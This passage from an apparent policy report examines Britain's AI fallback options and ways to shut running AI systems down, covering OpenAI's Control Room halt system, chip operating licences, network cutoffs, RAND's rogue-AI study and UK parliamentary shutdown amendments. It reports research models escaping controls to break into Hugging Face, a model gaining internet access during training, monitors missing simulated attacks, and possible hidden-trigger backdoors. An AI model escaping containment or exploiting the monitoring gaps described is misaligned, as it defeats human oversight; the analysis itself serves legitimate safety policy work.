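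Some developers do allow local use. Google sells a version of its Gemini model that runs on a customer's own disconnected machines. The American government also encourages exports of this kind. consensusdrift's *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty* describes packages of infrastructure, models and applications that Washington offers to adapt to each partner's needs. The White House science office holds that a country can be sovereign without training its own frontier model if it controls things such as where its data is stored. This view suits a country that wants to sell models, but it doesn't address who can stop the model, which is the reason for having a fallback.

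A developer can protect its weights by encrypting them so that they run only on approved chips. But if the company must renew the key every month, an American order could stop the British copy within a month. A safer arrangement would put the encrypted weights on British machines and leave the key with a British official, who could use it only if the normal service stopped. The developer would still have some protection against theft. The United States would have to license the transfer before any crisis.

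Britain would then need the American government to promise not to forbid the use of that copy later. This would be an access guarantee between governments of the kind that Woodward and Rogoyski recommend. The Council for Science and Technology, which advises ministers, has also asked for trusted access to leading models, according to EconoTimes' *Council for Science and Technology Urges UK AI Sovereignty Plan* (2026). A useful guarantee might contain:

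- a list of British services that may keep using any model already delivered;
- at least 90 days' notice before the United States restricts a model for other British users;
- a duty to show AISI the evidence if the reason is safety, since Britain might want to stop using the model too.

A change of president could end such a promise, as could a quarrel like the one that interrupted the Technology Prosperity Deal. But the promise would protect Britain better once the weights and the key were in Britain, because an American government that broke it could still punish Britain but couldn't turn the model off. Britain would still lose updates and new versions, so its copy would gradually fall behind the frontier.

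### An open-weight model

Britain can get an open-weight model without negotiating with anyone, and the best ones are now good enough for much public work. In June 2026 the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at carrying out tasks on its own, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) argues that models near the frontier are good enough for the overwhelming majority of uses, including healthcare. One investor quoted in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) expected open models to eventually handle 95% of businesses' queries.

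The difference is larger in advanced hacking, where Kimi K3 did much worse than the leading American models in AISI's July tests, but the gap has been narrowing. Willison (2026) quotes a September evaluation in which Anthropic asked models to take over programs by exploiting flaws in them. GLM-5.3, a newer Chinese model, succeeded in 4% of trials, whereas GLM-5.2 had never succeeded. Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in 6%.

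Britain can store these models very cheaply. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.4 terabytes when compressed to half a byte each and fit on one hard disk. Running the model takes more hardware because the weights have to be in the chips' fast memory. Isambard-AI would need about 15 chips just to load one copy.

The strongest open-weight models come from China, and this worries people for several reasons. A developer could have trained a model to behave badly in response to a hidden signal, and testers might miss this behaviour. Running the model on machines with no internet connection stops it from sending data to Beijing, but it could still give bad advice. China may also stop supplying new models. *Qwen3.7-Max challenges Google for third place* reports that Alibaba, a leading Chinese developer, has kept the weights of its top models private since late 2025.

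The United States may object as well. In July 2026 it was reportedly considering limits on Americans' use of Chinese open models. The University of Surrey warns that if the United States asked allies to adopt the same limits, one government would control both a country's main supply and its fallback.

American companies disagreed about the idea. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others signed a statement arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed ones is dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell closed models and compete with the Chinese ones, were arguing the opposite to officials that week. The Little Tech Association, which represents start-ups, suggested distinguishing between models that a Chinese company operates remotely and public weights that somebody runs at home. Britain could reasonably adopt that distinction, since anyone with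 a downloaded copy of Kimi K3 can run it without Moonshot's permission.

Britain might not resist pressure for long. In January 2020 Boris Johnson's government decided to let the Chinese company Huawei supply part of Britain's 5G mobile network. In May the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips, and in July the British government ordered operators to remove Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of 2027. Removing a model would be much easier than removing thousands of radio masts, if a replacement was ready.

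Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep copies of lawfully obtained weights, along with the machines to run them, rather than depend on downloading the weights later. Britain should also test at least one model from outside China, such as one from the French company Mistral, even if it is weaker.

### Choosing a fallback for ambulance calls

Only the last two routes could give a public service a fallback soon for a modest price.

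| Route | Capability | Cost | Earliest use | Who could still stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lumen Sovereign | Untested | Chip time worth £1–2 million, plus staff and data | Early 2027 | Cosine or a new owner, unless customers hold the weights; a British court |
| Middle-power model | Possibly near the frontier | About £4.9 billion for Britain's share of the first machine | Around 2030 | The United States, by withholding chips; the host, for later models |
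| Foreign model on British machines | Frontier at first, then ageing | Machines plus a negotiated fee | Months after an agreement | The developer or its government, if either controls the key |
| Open-weight model | Usually some months behind | Machines, often with no fee | Hours if somebody has prepared it | Nobody for existing copies; the developer for new versions |

Suppose English ambulance services take 30,000 emergency calls a day and use an American frontier model to transcribe them, draft the record and remind call handlers of questions they have missed. A person still decides which ambulance to send. The model saves 90 seconds a call, or 750 hours of work a day. The services have £20 million to spend over five years on a fallback.

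If the busiest hour brings 2,500 calls and each uses 50,000 tokens, the fallback must process about 35,000 tokens a second. At 1,000 tokens a second per chip, 48 chips are enough with some to spare. A second site with another 48 would protect against fire or a power cut. Over five years the services would pay:

- £5.4 million for 96 chips, at the $75,000 each assumed for the supercomputer;
- £2.2 million for electricity;
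- £6 million for 12 engineers;
- £4 million for connecting the system, testing it for safety and rehearsing each year.

That comes to £17.6 million and leaves £2.4 million for the model. The same £20 million would pay for about 0.4% of Britain's share of the joint machine, or 0.1% of a frontier machine that Britain bought alone. Neither would help the ambulance services in 2027. Lumen could run on the 96 chips if its licence cost less than £2.4 million, but the services can't judge it until Cosine releases results.

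Suppose that staff need a day to switch over, that a Chinese open-weight model then saves 75 seconds a call, and that a weaker one from elsewhere saves 60. A cut-off as long as June's would have these effects:

| Fallback | Hours of work lost in 19 days |
|---|---|
| None | 14,250 |
| Chinese open-weight model | 3,000 |
| Weaker open-weight model | 5,250 |
| Hosted frontier model, if it keeps running | 750 |
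| Hosted frontier model, if the order stops it too | 14,250 |

If Britain had only one fallback, the hosted frontier model would be a better choice than the Chinese one as long as the chance of the same order stopping the hosted model too was below one in six. The chance might be that low if Britain held the key and had a guarantee from Washington, but it would be far higher if the developer kept the key.

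The ambulance services do not have to rely on one model, because the same chips can run an open-weight model or a licensed frontier model, and the open weights fit on one disk. They should buy the machines first, install and test an open-weight model, and then add a licensed frontier model if a developer will supply one for the money left over. They could then fall back on the open-weight model if the licensed one became unavailable.

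If Washington made Britain give up the Chinese model, the weaker one would still save 9,000 of the 14,250 hours. The ambulance services could accept that loss. A team that searches for unknown flaws in hospital software might not, because its work depends much more on having the best model, so it would have a stronger reason to pay for a hosted one.

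## How a running AI system can be shut down

Running a model on British machines protects the ambulance services from a foreign order, but it also adds another copy that somebody might have to stop. In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking skills, OpenAI's research models got past the company's controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* points out that there is no single off switch for such an emergency, because powerful AI systems run on many computers at once. Somebody has to choose where to interrupt them, and the methods with the widest reach also do the most damage to other systems.

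| What to stop | Who can act | How fast | What else stops | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent's credentials | The organisation using the agent | Seconds to minutes | The agent's useful work | Other customers' agents |
| A provider's service | The developer or cloud company | Hours or less | Every product built on the model | Copies that others run |
| A training or research job | The developer | 35 seconds after a decision, at OpenAI | The experiment | Weights already saved |
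| A data centre | Its operator or the host government | Minutes to hours | Every customer's work in the building | Copies in other buildings |
| Chips that need a licence | Whoever issues the licences | Up to the length of a licence | All work on those chips | Chips made without the mechanism |
| Network links | Network companies and governments | Minutes for one site; about a day for much of the internet | Anything that needs the connection | The model, which keeps running |

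### Stopping an agent or a service

An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, using other software. A hospital might use one to install security patches. The agent needs credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let it into the hospital's servers. If it started altering patient records, the IT staff could revoke those credentials and the servers would refuse its next request, even though the model would still be running in an American data centre.

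The software company MuleSoft sells a product called Agent Kill Switch for shutting down AI agents. According to Axios, an operator can halt one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, a whole company's account. The narrower options matter to a hospital that uses agents to patch its software, because a shutdown stops the patching as well as the fault. The hospital also has to keep a record of which credentials each agent holds, or staff will have to look for them during the emergency.

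If the fault is in the model, every other hospital using it has the same problem, and the developer has to withdraw the model, as Anthropic did in June under the American export order. A developer can do this quickly because its public service runs through a few central systems, but this also means that many products fail together. *Elevated Errors On API* (OpenAI, 2026) records that a fault on 9 November 2026 caused errors in 14 parts of the interface through which other companies use OpenAI's models, including the parts for agents, audio and logging in. The fault was accidental and only degraded the service, but a deliberate shutdown could affect just as many products.

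### OpenAI's central halt system

Models still in training are a harder case. They have not finished their safety training, and they take far more actions than people can check one by one. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, explains how the company tries to contain them. It trains frontier models without an internet connection, monitors all their output, and uses a central system called Control Room to stop them. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) describes the steps:

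1. Monitoring models examine the reasoning and actions of the model in training. Depending on the risk, they alert staff or pause the job themselves.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends its identification number to Control Room.
3. The next time the job asks for output from the model, the servers check whether it still has permission and refuse the request.

The servers keep recent permissions in a temporary store, so they may accept an old one for up to 35 seconds. OpenAI is trying to remove this delay. Because the servers enforce the decision, a job halts even if the researcher forgot to write a stop function into it.

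Refusing output also stops reinforcement learning, because the model must produce output to attempt the tasks, and training then strengthens whatever earned a high score. It would not by itself stop pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict existing text. An operator would have to stop pretraining through the software that assigns chips to jobs.

OpenAI's *Control Room* adds that model output also stops if the halt system fails. A laboratory can tolerate that because it loses only some experiments. An ambulance service might prefer output to continue, because otherwise a fault in the halt system would stop the transcription of emergency calls.

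The 35 seconds begin when a person or the monitoring system decides to stop the job, and reaching that decision can take much longer. On 20 September an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access during a training task. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the job. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had said that staff should pause the activity behind the company's most serious alerts unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If this alert was in that class, staff took five times as long as the rule allowed. OpenAI wants shutdown to become fully automatic for severe problems, which would remove the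 wait but also stop some harmless work.

After the September incident, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. It investigated the cause and added network blocks in two independent layers. It had already paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes that pause as the company's first in development over safety. In August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

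Both pauses show that a leading developer can stop important work for days and then restart it, without withdrawing its products from customers. They are weaker evidence that a government could make a developer stop, because OpenAI chose what to pause and when to resume, and its own engineers carried out the decision.

A halt system also depends on somebody noticing the problem. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it watches, although this varies a lot between jobs. At that rate, the emergency service of 3,500 chips costed earlier for Britain would need another 700 for monitoring. Monitoring can also miss attacks. Anthropic tested its monitors ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks, according to Axios. The monitors caught eight of the attacks every time and never caught 20 of them. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so the result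 does not show what share of real incidents its monitors would miss.

### Powering down a data centre

If a developer will not or cannot stop a model, the next step is to ask the data centre operator, who can use the control plane to shut down particular servers and leave the rest running. Disconnecting the building from the grid achieves little until somebody on site also turns off the backup batteries and generators. Every customer in the building then loses service, possibly including organisations the shutdown was meant to protect, such as a hospital.

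This method needs no special technology, and it works on foreign-owned data centres too. But a large provider runs the same model in many buildings, often in several countries. If a model ran in Slough and Virginia, British officials could enter only the Slough building, and the provider's software might automatically send the work to Virginia, as it would after any local failure. Whether British ministers should have a legal power to order such a shutdown is a separate dispute.

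### Chips that need permission to run

In January 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a way to shut down AI chips remotely. Each chip would need an operating licence, a digital permission that expires. A security component inside the chip would check the licence and stop the chip from working if the issuer had not renewed it. CNAS (2024) suggested starting with firmware, the basic software built into a chip. Manufacturers could add an early version through updates to chips they were exporting to places with a high risk of smuggling, and build stronger protection into later designs.

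The length of the licence determines how quickly the method works. Suppose licences last *L* days, their expiry dates are evenly spread, and no chip renews early. If the issuer stops renewing them, then after *d* days:

share of chips stopped = min(*d* / *L*, 1)

With 30-day licences, half the chips would still be running after 15 days, which is far too slow for an emergency. One-day licences would stop all of them within a day. But the chips would shut down at the same rate if the issuer stopped by accident. A three-day computer failure at the licensing office would disable 10% of the chips on 30-day licences and every chip on one-day licences. A government that wanted a fast off switch would therefore need a very reliable licensing office, with several sites and staff on duty at night.

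Some chips already have part of the technology, a security module that accepts only approved firmware. The difficulty is securing the licence check against an owner who has the chip in a workshop and wants to defeat it. CNAS thought different defences were needed against owners who mostly cooperate, those who cheat in secret and those who openly attack the mechanism. A later design would put thousands of small security blocks in each chip, each checking for permission separately, so that security would not depend on any single component. Manufacturers could build these blocks only into future chips.

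By late 2026 American politicians were still mainly discussing how to locate chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of advanced AI chips, to prevent smuggling to China. The methods under consideration are inspections, statements from companies, and signals from the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They never put it in writing. Even if Foster is right, a chip that can report its location would need further development before it could be shut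 down on command.

CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says the bill would have the Commerce and Defense departments look at additional mechanisms, such as protection against tampering or the ability to slow a chip down, which the government could make compulsory within two years. Congress's most immediate concern was sales. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. The main one would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

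If an American agency issued the operating licences, Isambard-AI would no longer be sovereign compute, even though the public owns it and British engineers run it. The US government could let the licences lapse over a trade dispute as easily as over a dangerous model. A thief who obtained the issuer's signing keys might be able to approve chips that should stay off. An attacker who disabled the licensing office could stop hospitals' chips, because their licences would run out and could not be renewed.

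In the 1990s the US National Security Agency designed the Clipper chip to secure communications, with a back door that let officials read private data. CNAS (2024) favoured more research on chip controls but cited the Clipper chip's serious privacy and security flaws as a warning. The comparison is imperfect because an operating licence need not give anyone access to data, but the issuer's keys would be just as tempting to steal.

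Splitting the authority to renew licences among several countries would reduce the danger of one country turning off the others' chips. If five countries each held a key and any three could renew a licence, it would take three refusals to stop the chips. This would protect Britain from one hostile government but make an urgent shutdown slower. The countries would also have to persuade every maker of advanced chips to include the mechanism, or buyers who disliked it would buy chips without it.

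### Cutting networks, and RAND's last resorts

Disconnecting one data centre from the internet is fairly simple. It cuts the model off from the outside world but keeps the machines running, so investigators can examine what happened. OpenAI's research clusters already work without a live connection, partly for containment. Shutting down the whole internet would be far harder.

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the American research organisation RAND, studied what the United States could do alone and at short notice if a rogue AI had spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) found serious problems with all three options he considered: shutting down the internet, using nuclear explosions in space to damage electronics, and releasing other AI programs to fight the rogue one.

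One way to disrupt the internet is to shut down the root servers at the top of its address system, which turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run these servers, nine of them based in the United States. Many other computers keep copies of the addresses, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder still, because the world has more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. One of the exchanges he names is in London.

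Shutting down the internet would disrupt payments, public safety, traffic control, military systems and the industrial controls that run essential services. The shutdown might contain the AI without eliminating it, and people would then have to find and remove it without using the internet to coordinate.

Nuclear explosions at high altitude would be a worse option. Each creates an electromagnetic pulse that can wreck electronics on the ground, but buildings weaken it. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States with a strong enough pulse would take 50 to 100 explosions, and that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The explosions could ruin the electricity supply without destroying the computers inside well-shielded data centres. Other nuclear powers might also mistake them for the start of a war. AI programs sent to hunt the rogue system would do less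 physical damage, but they are speculative and could escape control themselves.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has already spread worldwide, and that governments should therefore focus on prevention and on planning together in advance. His paper is a preliminary study of an extreme case and intentionally excludes local measures, so it is not evidence that a government would be unable to stop one model in a known building. When officials know where the target is, Vermeer suggests cutting power to a group of data centres or a region as a better option.

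Officials may not know who is behind an attack by AI agents. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to find out who was behind the attack, because that affected how they should deal with other countries. An official who cuts off a foreign data centre on a mistaken guess could start a second crisis while the first continues.

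### Copies, and the people who need the service

Stopping a model does not delete its weights. Training jobs save them at intervals, and a developer that closes a public service still has them on its disks. If the developer has licensed copies to other organisations, as Britain might want for its fallback, each holder has to stop its own copy. The developer can keep a list of these holders and require them by contract to stop, but it has no such list for stolen copies.

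Nobody has a complete list of the copies of an open-weight model. Kimi K3 fits on one hard disk, so a government that wanted to find every copy would have to search an enormous number of places. But a copy does nothing until somebody runs it, and loading this model takes about 15 chips like those in Isambard-AI. A government could therefore look for the chips instead. That works well for a data centre with thousands of chips, because it needs a grid connection measured in megawatts. It works less well for 15 chips, which might draw 30 kilowatts, about as much as ten kettles, and which many ordinary companies could house.

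One partial answer is to encrypt the weights so that they run only on approved chips, as a developer might do for a copy hosted in Britain. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), a proposal for security hardware in AI chips, lists this and expiring licences among its options. Together they would make a stolen copy useless on other machines and stop a copy on approved chips when its licence expired. The developer has to encrypt the weights before they leave its control, so this would not help with Kimi K3 or any other model whose weights are already public.

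The remaining limit on shutting down a model is the number of people who depend on it. If the ambulance services had to turn off their main model because it was dangerous, they would lose the same 750 hours of work a day as in a foreign cut-off. A licensed copy on British machines would have the same fault and would have to stop too. A fallback meant for safety shutdowns as well as foreign orders therefore has to include a different model. Without one, stopping the dangerous model would make emergency calls take longer, which would give the official making the decision a good reason to keep it running while waiting for more evidence.

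## Giving ministers an emergency power to shut AI down

Officials need legal authority to stop a dangerous AI system if its owner won't. In the summer of 2026, some MPs and then some peers tried to add that authority to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Andy Burnham's government rejected their proposals and put forward its own powers, aimed mainly at companies that supply essential services.

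### The Clement-Jones amendment

Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed the Lords version with Baroness Kidron, an independent, and Baroness Harding, a Conservative. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) contains the text as it stood on 26 August. The clause would have allowed regulations giving a secretary of state "last-resort powers", rather than creating those powers directly, so a government that disliked the idea could have chosen not to make the regulations.

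Before giving an order, the secretary of state would have needed reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- something had compromised the security or operation of a computer system covered by the bill, such as one that runs an essential service;
- an AI system had caused or contributed to this, whether or not a person was directing it;
- the result was a "catastrophic risk", meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

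Reasonable grounds is a much lower standard than proof, which suits an emergency when nobody is yet sure what is happening. But the first condition would have made ministers wait for something to go wrong. Even if AISI had found in a test that a model could take over the electricity grid, the secretary of state could not have used the power until a real system was in trouble.

The order could have covered a whole data centre, or one AI system available to many people in Britain or to the operators of essential services. Data centre operators and AI providers would have had to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, keep a secure line open to the government and hold regular exercises. After a shutdown they would have had to report on the incident and prevent a repeat before restarting. Anyone who failed to meet these requirements could have gone to prison for up to two years.

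The secretary of state would have had to explain the order to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in each House. If officials suspected that a company was breaking the rules, they could have closed its premises or turned off its systems themselves. The company could then have asked the High Court to cancel the action or award compensation.

These safeguards had gaps. The right to compensation applied only when officials stepped in, so a company that obeyed the original order at once would apparently not have qualified. The order also had no expiry date. The peers had inserted a paragraph on prison sentences without updating the cross-references, so the duty to notify a company of its rights referred to the wrong powers. Parliamentary lawyers could have corrected the cross-references quickly, but adding an expiry date would have required deciding how long an emergency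 should last.

Peers considered the bill in committee on 1 and 3 September, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. By 4 September they had moved past the part that the clause would have joined. This kind of committee does not hold votes, and one objection blocks an amendment, so the clause could not have got into the bill there against the government's wishes.

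### What MPs had tried

Most of the wording matched an earlier Commons proposal. Sobel's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) had the support of seven other Labour MPs, two Conservatives, one Plaid Cymru MP and an independent. They included George Freeman, a former Conservative science minister, and John McDonnell, a former Labour shadow chancellor. Sobel's version placed duties only on data centre operators. The peers added duties for companies that deploy AI, which matters because a developer can often stop one model without shutting down the whole data centre.

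The Commons passed the bill on 16 June and sent it to the Lords without Sobel's clause. MPs also voted by 255 to 77 against making the government publish a digital sovereignty strategy, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The strategy would have covered reliance on foreign technology. The vote came four days after the American order to Anthropic. Kidron and another peer, Baroness Ludford, proposed similar strategies in the Lords.

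Two other Lords amendments would have let Britain act before an emergency. One, from Clement-Jones, would have let AISI set safety standards for certain frontier models, inspect them and require a company to suspend one that failed. The other, from Kidron, Clement-Jones and Harding, would have drawn "red lines" around abilities such as evading shutdown or greatly speeding up sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure. AI services covered by the bill would have needed AISI's approval before anyone could offer them in Britain.

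The red lines would have been very hard to apply because testers cannot easily prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability, even though they can show that it has one. Anthropic's Mythos 5 might well have failed because of its hacking skills, and Britain would then have banned a model that many of its politicians were alarmed to lose in June.

### Whether Britain can "turn AI off"

The Cabinet Office rejected the last-resort power on Friday 11 September. Lloyd reported its statement that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off". That is true of AI as a whole, because no minister could recall every copy of an open-weight model or close a data centre in Virginia. But Clement-Jones had proposed a way to stop a particular system or building, which Britain can do when the machines are on its soil.

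Another objection was that the power would miss the systems that matter most. Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, quotes a critic who expected superintelligences to come from the United States. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes an American company that uses its most capable systems internally before releasing them to the public. In that case, a British order to withdraw a product would come too late.

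Clement-Jones called the power a "vital safety net", according to ITPro. It could be worth having even if it helped in only some emergencies, and the two sides were mostly talking about different ones.

| Threat | Would a British shutdown power help? |
|---|---|
| A faulty agent on British servers disrupts several water companies | Yes, if officials act before the damage is done |
| Criminals rent British servers to attack hospitals with an open-weight model | Yes, until they rent servers elsewhere |
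| A model in Virginia damages hospitals that use it | Partly, because the hospitals can disconnect it |
| An American laboratory loses control of an unreleased model | Very little |
| A model helps somebody make a biological weapon | No, unless it also compromises a computer system |
| A foreign government withdraws a model | No; Britain needs a fallback |

An order could physically stop only the AI computing capacity that Britain hosts, about 4% of the world's total. Critics are right that it could not physically stop the rest. That is a good reason to seek foreign cooperation, but not a reason to deny ministers the power to stop a dangerous system in Britain.

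A better argument against the power is that ministers might use it by mistake. Suppose that closing a data centre for a day would cost its customers £50 million, and that leaving a dangerous model running would cause £5 billion of damage. On money alone, closing the data centre makes sense if there is more than a 1% chance that the model is dangerous. At that threshold, ministers would order many shutdowns for false alarms, and some would disrupt hospitals. The clause required a "reasonable likelihood" of catastrophe without defining it, so one minister might have acted at 5% and another waited for 50%. Stopping one AI system rather than the whole data centre would cost less and make it easier to act early.

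### Powers that already exist

Ministers may already be able to order a shutdown. Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the government make emergency regulations with nearly the force of an act of Parliament. An emergency includes a threat of serious damage to human welfare through the loss of water, energy, communications or health services, so a severe AI attack on the water supply would probably qualify. The regulations have to be urgent, necessary and proportionate. They lapse after 30 days, or sooner if Parliament does not approve them within seven days of receiving them.

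| Power | How it could help | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Contingencies Act 2004, Part 2 | Ministers could order a data centre or AI provider to stop | Nobody has to install equipment or rehearse beforehand |
| Communications Act 2003, section 132 | Ministers could have the regulator, Ofcom, suspend or restrict a network provider | The model would keep running |
| Police search warrants | Officers could seize servers as evidence | Police must suspect a crime, and large systems are hard to remove |
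| National Security and Investment Act 2021 | Ministers could block or reverse the sale of an AI company | It applies only when somebody acquires a company or asset |

Clause 43 of the cyber bill would also allow ministers to direct regulated companies to deal with risks to national security. This power might be broad enough for them to order a data centre operator to turn off particular servers. Ministers promised to lay copies of these directions before Parliament by default, with exceptions for national security, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

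The Clement-Jones amendment would therefore have added less legal authority than its supporters and opponents implied. Its main benefit would have been preparation. Under the 2004 act, ministers could sign an order and then find that nobody at the data centre knew how to check that it was genuine, or which servers to stop. Ministers did not use Part 2 of the act even in the Covid-19 pandemic, so they would be trying it for the first time in a crisis that might last only a few hours. The government could meet most of the supporters' concerns by requiring secure lines and annual exercises, without creating a new shutdown power.

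### Ordering customers to disconnect

When the government rejected the amendment, it was already seeking another way to stop dangerous technology. In August it proposed letting ministers order essential services to stop using a supplier's products or disable equipment they had already installed. According to *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026), the proposal adapts the powers Britain used against Huawei. It would extend them to energy, water, transport, health, data centres and companies that manage other organisations' computers.

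The order would go to the British customer, so the AI supplier could be anywhere in the world. If an American AI agent threatened a water company's controls, ministers could tell the company to disconnect it. They would need to consider the order necessary and proportionate for national security, but would not have to wait for an attack. The cyber security minister said the powers would let the government act "before a threat materialises".

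Under the procedure in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026), ministers would first name the organisations, or kinds of organisation, that could receive orders. Both Houses would normally have to approve that list, but in an urgent case it could take effect immediately and last 28 days without their approval. Ministers would consult the customer and the supplier where practicable, unless secrecy was necessary for national security.

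Parliament would learn much less about these orders than about a last-resort shutdown. Ministers would publish a notice and an annual count, but could leave out sensitive details and forbid the customer to discuss the order. They would not have to name the supplier publicly or send it a copy. Secrecy is sensible while officials are fixing a security flaw that attackers could use, but it is harder to justify a year later, when Parliament needs to know whether ministers acted because the product was dangerous or because its foreign supplier was unpopular.

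A week before the Cabinet Office's refusal, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were also exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks. The government therefore accepted that it might have to stop people in Britain from using a particular model, even though it opposed a general shutdown power.

### The October clause on AI developers

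On 19 October the government proposed another clause, this one about AI developers. Its stated aim was to understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that regulations and consultation with industry would follow.

Smith (2026) is more critical in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. The government would gain very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make developers run their own tests and penalise those that refused. The clause relied on the bill's category of "critical supplier", a company whose failure could seriously disrupt an essential service.

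An energy company that uses AI to predict faults in its network shows how far this could reach:

- If it buys access directly from an American developer, the developer is its immediate supplier.
- If it buys a tool from a British software firm that uses the American model, the developer is one step further away. In August, Clement-Jones and the Conservative peer Lord Arbuthnot had proposed covering such indirect suppliers, in UK Parliament's *Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee*.
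- If the software firm downloads a Chinese open-weight model, the developer may not know that the energy company exists. Smith thinks that both the model and its developer could still fall within the bill's scope.

An American developer with British customers and a London office has a lot to lose by refusing inspectors. A Chinese developer with no British business could ignore the letter. The government would then have to test the public weights itself or tell the energy company to stop using them, which would penalise the British customer instead of the developer.

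The size of the penalties would matter most to the American companies. As introduced, the bill allowed fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, for serious breaches of its ordinary duties. If ministers applied the same scale to AI developers, a company with a worldwide turnover of £20 billion could be fined up to £800 million.

Smith objects that this might make companies slower to release models in Britain, where regulation already causes some delays. She points out that somebody had just used OpenAI's tools to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language that experts think 70% of websites use. British defenders need such tools quickly. But the government also needs to know whether a tool that can find flaws is safe to connect to an energy network. It would reduce the delay by inspecting only the models that essential services use and by accepting good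 tests from other countries.

She also objected to the timing. The government introduced the bill in November 2025, and the Commons had finished its main work on it four months before this clause appeared. The Lords were due to debate the clause on Monday 26 October, a week after its publication. Smith thought this was probably the only real chance for either House to examine it. If the Lords agreed to the clause, MPs would see it only when the bill came back to them, usually for a short debate.

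Peers had discussed related ideas in September, and consultation could still improve the details. But the clause leaves the important decisions to regulations, which Parliament can normally only accept or reject, not amend. That makes a hurried debate on the clause more serious. Inspections could not have begun straight after a vote in favour, because the bill still had to complete its passage and the government had to consult companies and write the rules. Even then, the clause would mainly help officials discover that a model was dangerous, without giving them a quick way to stop it.

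### A separate AI bill

In September a parliamentary committee called for a bill devoted to AI. The magazine Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham had indicated international principles should come first. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had already given some of the reasons. He said Britain could not deal with openly distributed models alone, and argued that other obstacles already amounted to a ban on superintelligence in Britain.

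The cyber bill is an awkward place for rules about AI because amendments have to stay within its subject, the security of networks and information systems. Kidron's red lines had to describe help with chemical and biological weapons as a way to attack critical infrastructure. The last-resort clause was limited in the same way, since a model that helped somebody release a biological virus without compromising a computer would not have met its test. A separate bill could cover such dangers and models still in training.

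Putting international principles first has some advantages. A British law would not bind a laboratory in California, and developers might hold back products from a country with unusual rules. Other governments may also be more willing to negotiate with Britain if it has not already settled on its own system. Burnham hopes to agree the principles in the Manchester Compact in 2027.

A treaty does not give British ministers new powers over companies. If Britain promised other countries that it would stop dangerous training on its territory, Parliament would probably have to pass a law before ministers could keep that promise. The government could prepare the law now and bring parts of it into force once other countries had agreed. It has even less reason to delay emergency exercises at British data centres, because the exercises need no foreign cooperation.

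### One order, with the model in Slough

Suppose Parliament had passed the Clement-Jones clause and ministers had made the regulations. An AI agent running in a Slough data centre adjusts pumps for three water companies and installs software patches for 40 hospitals. At 2 am it starts closing valves and locking engineers out. The times below are invented.

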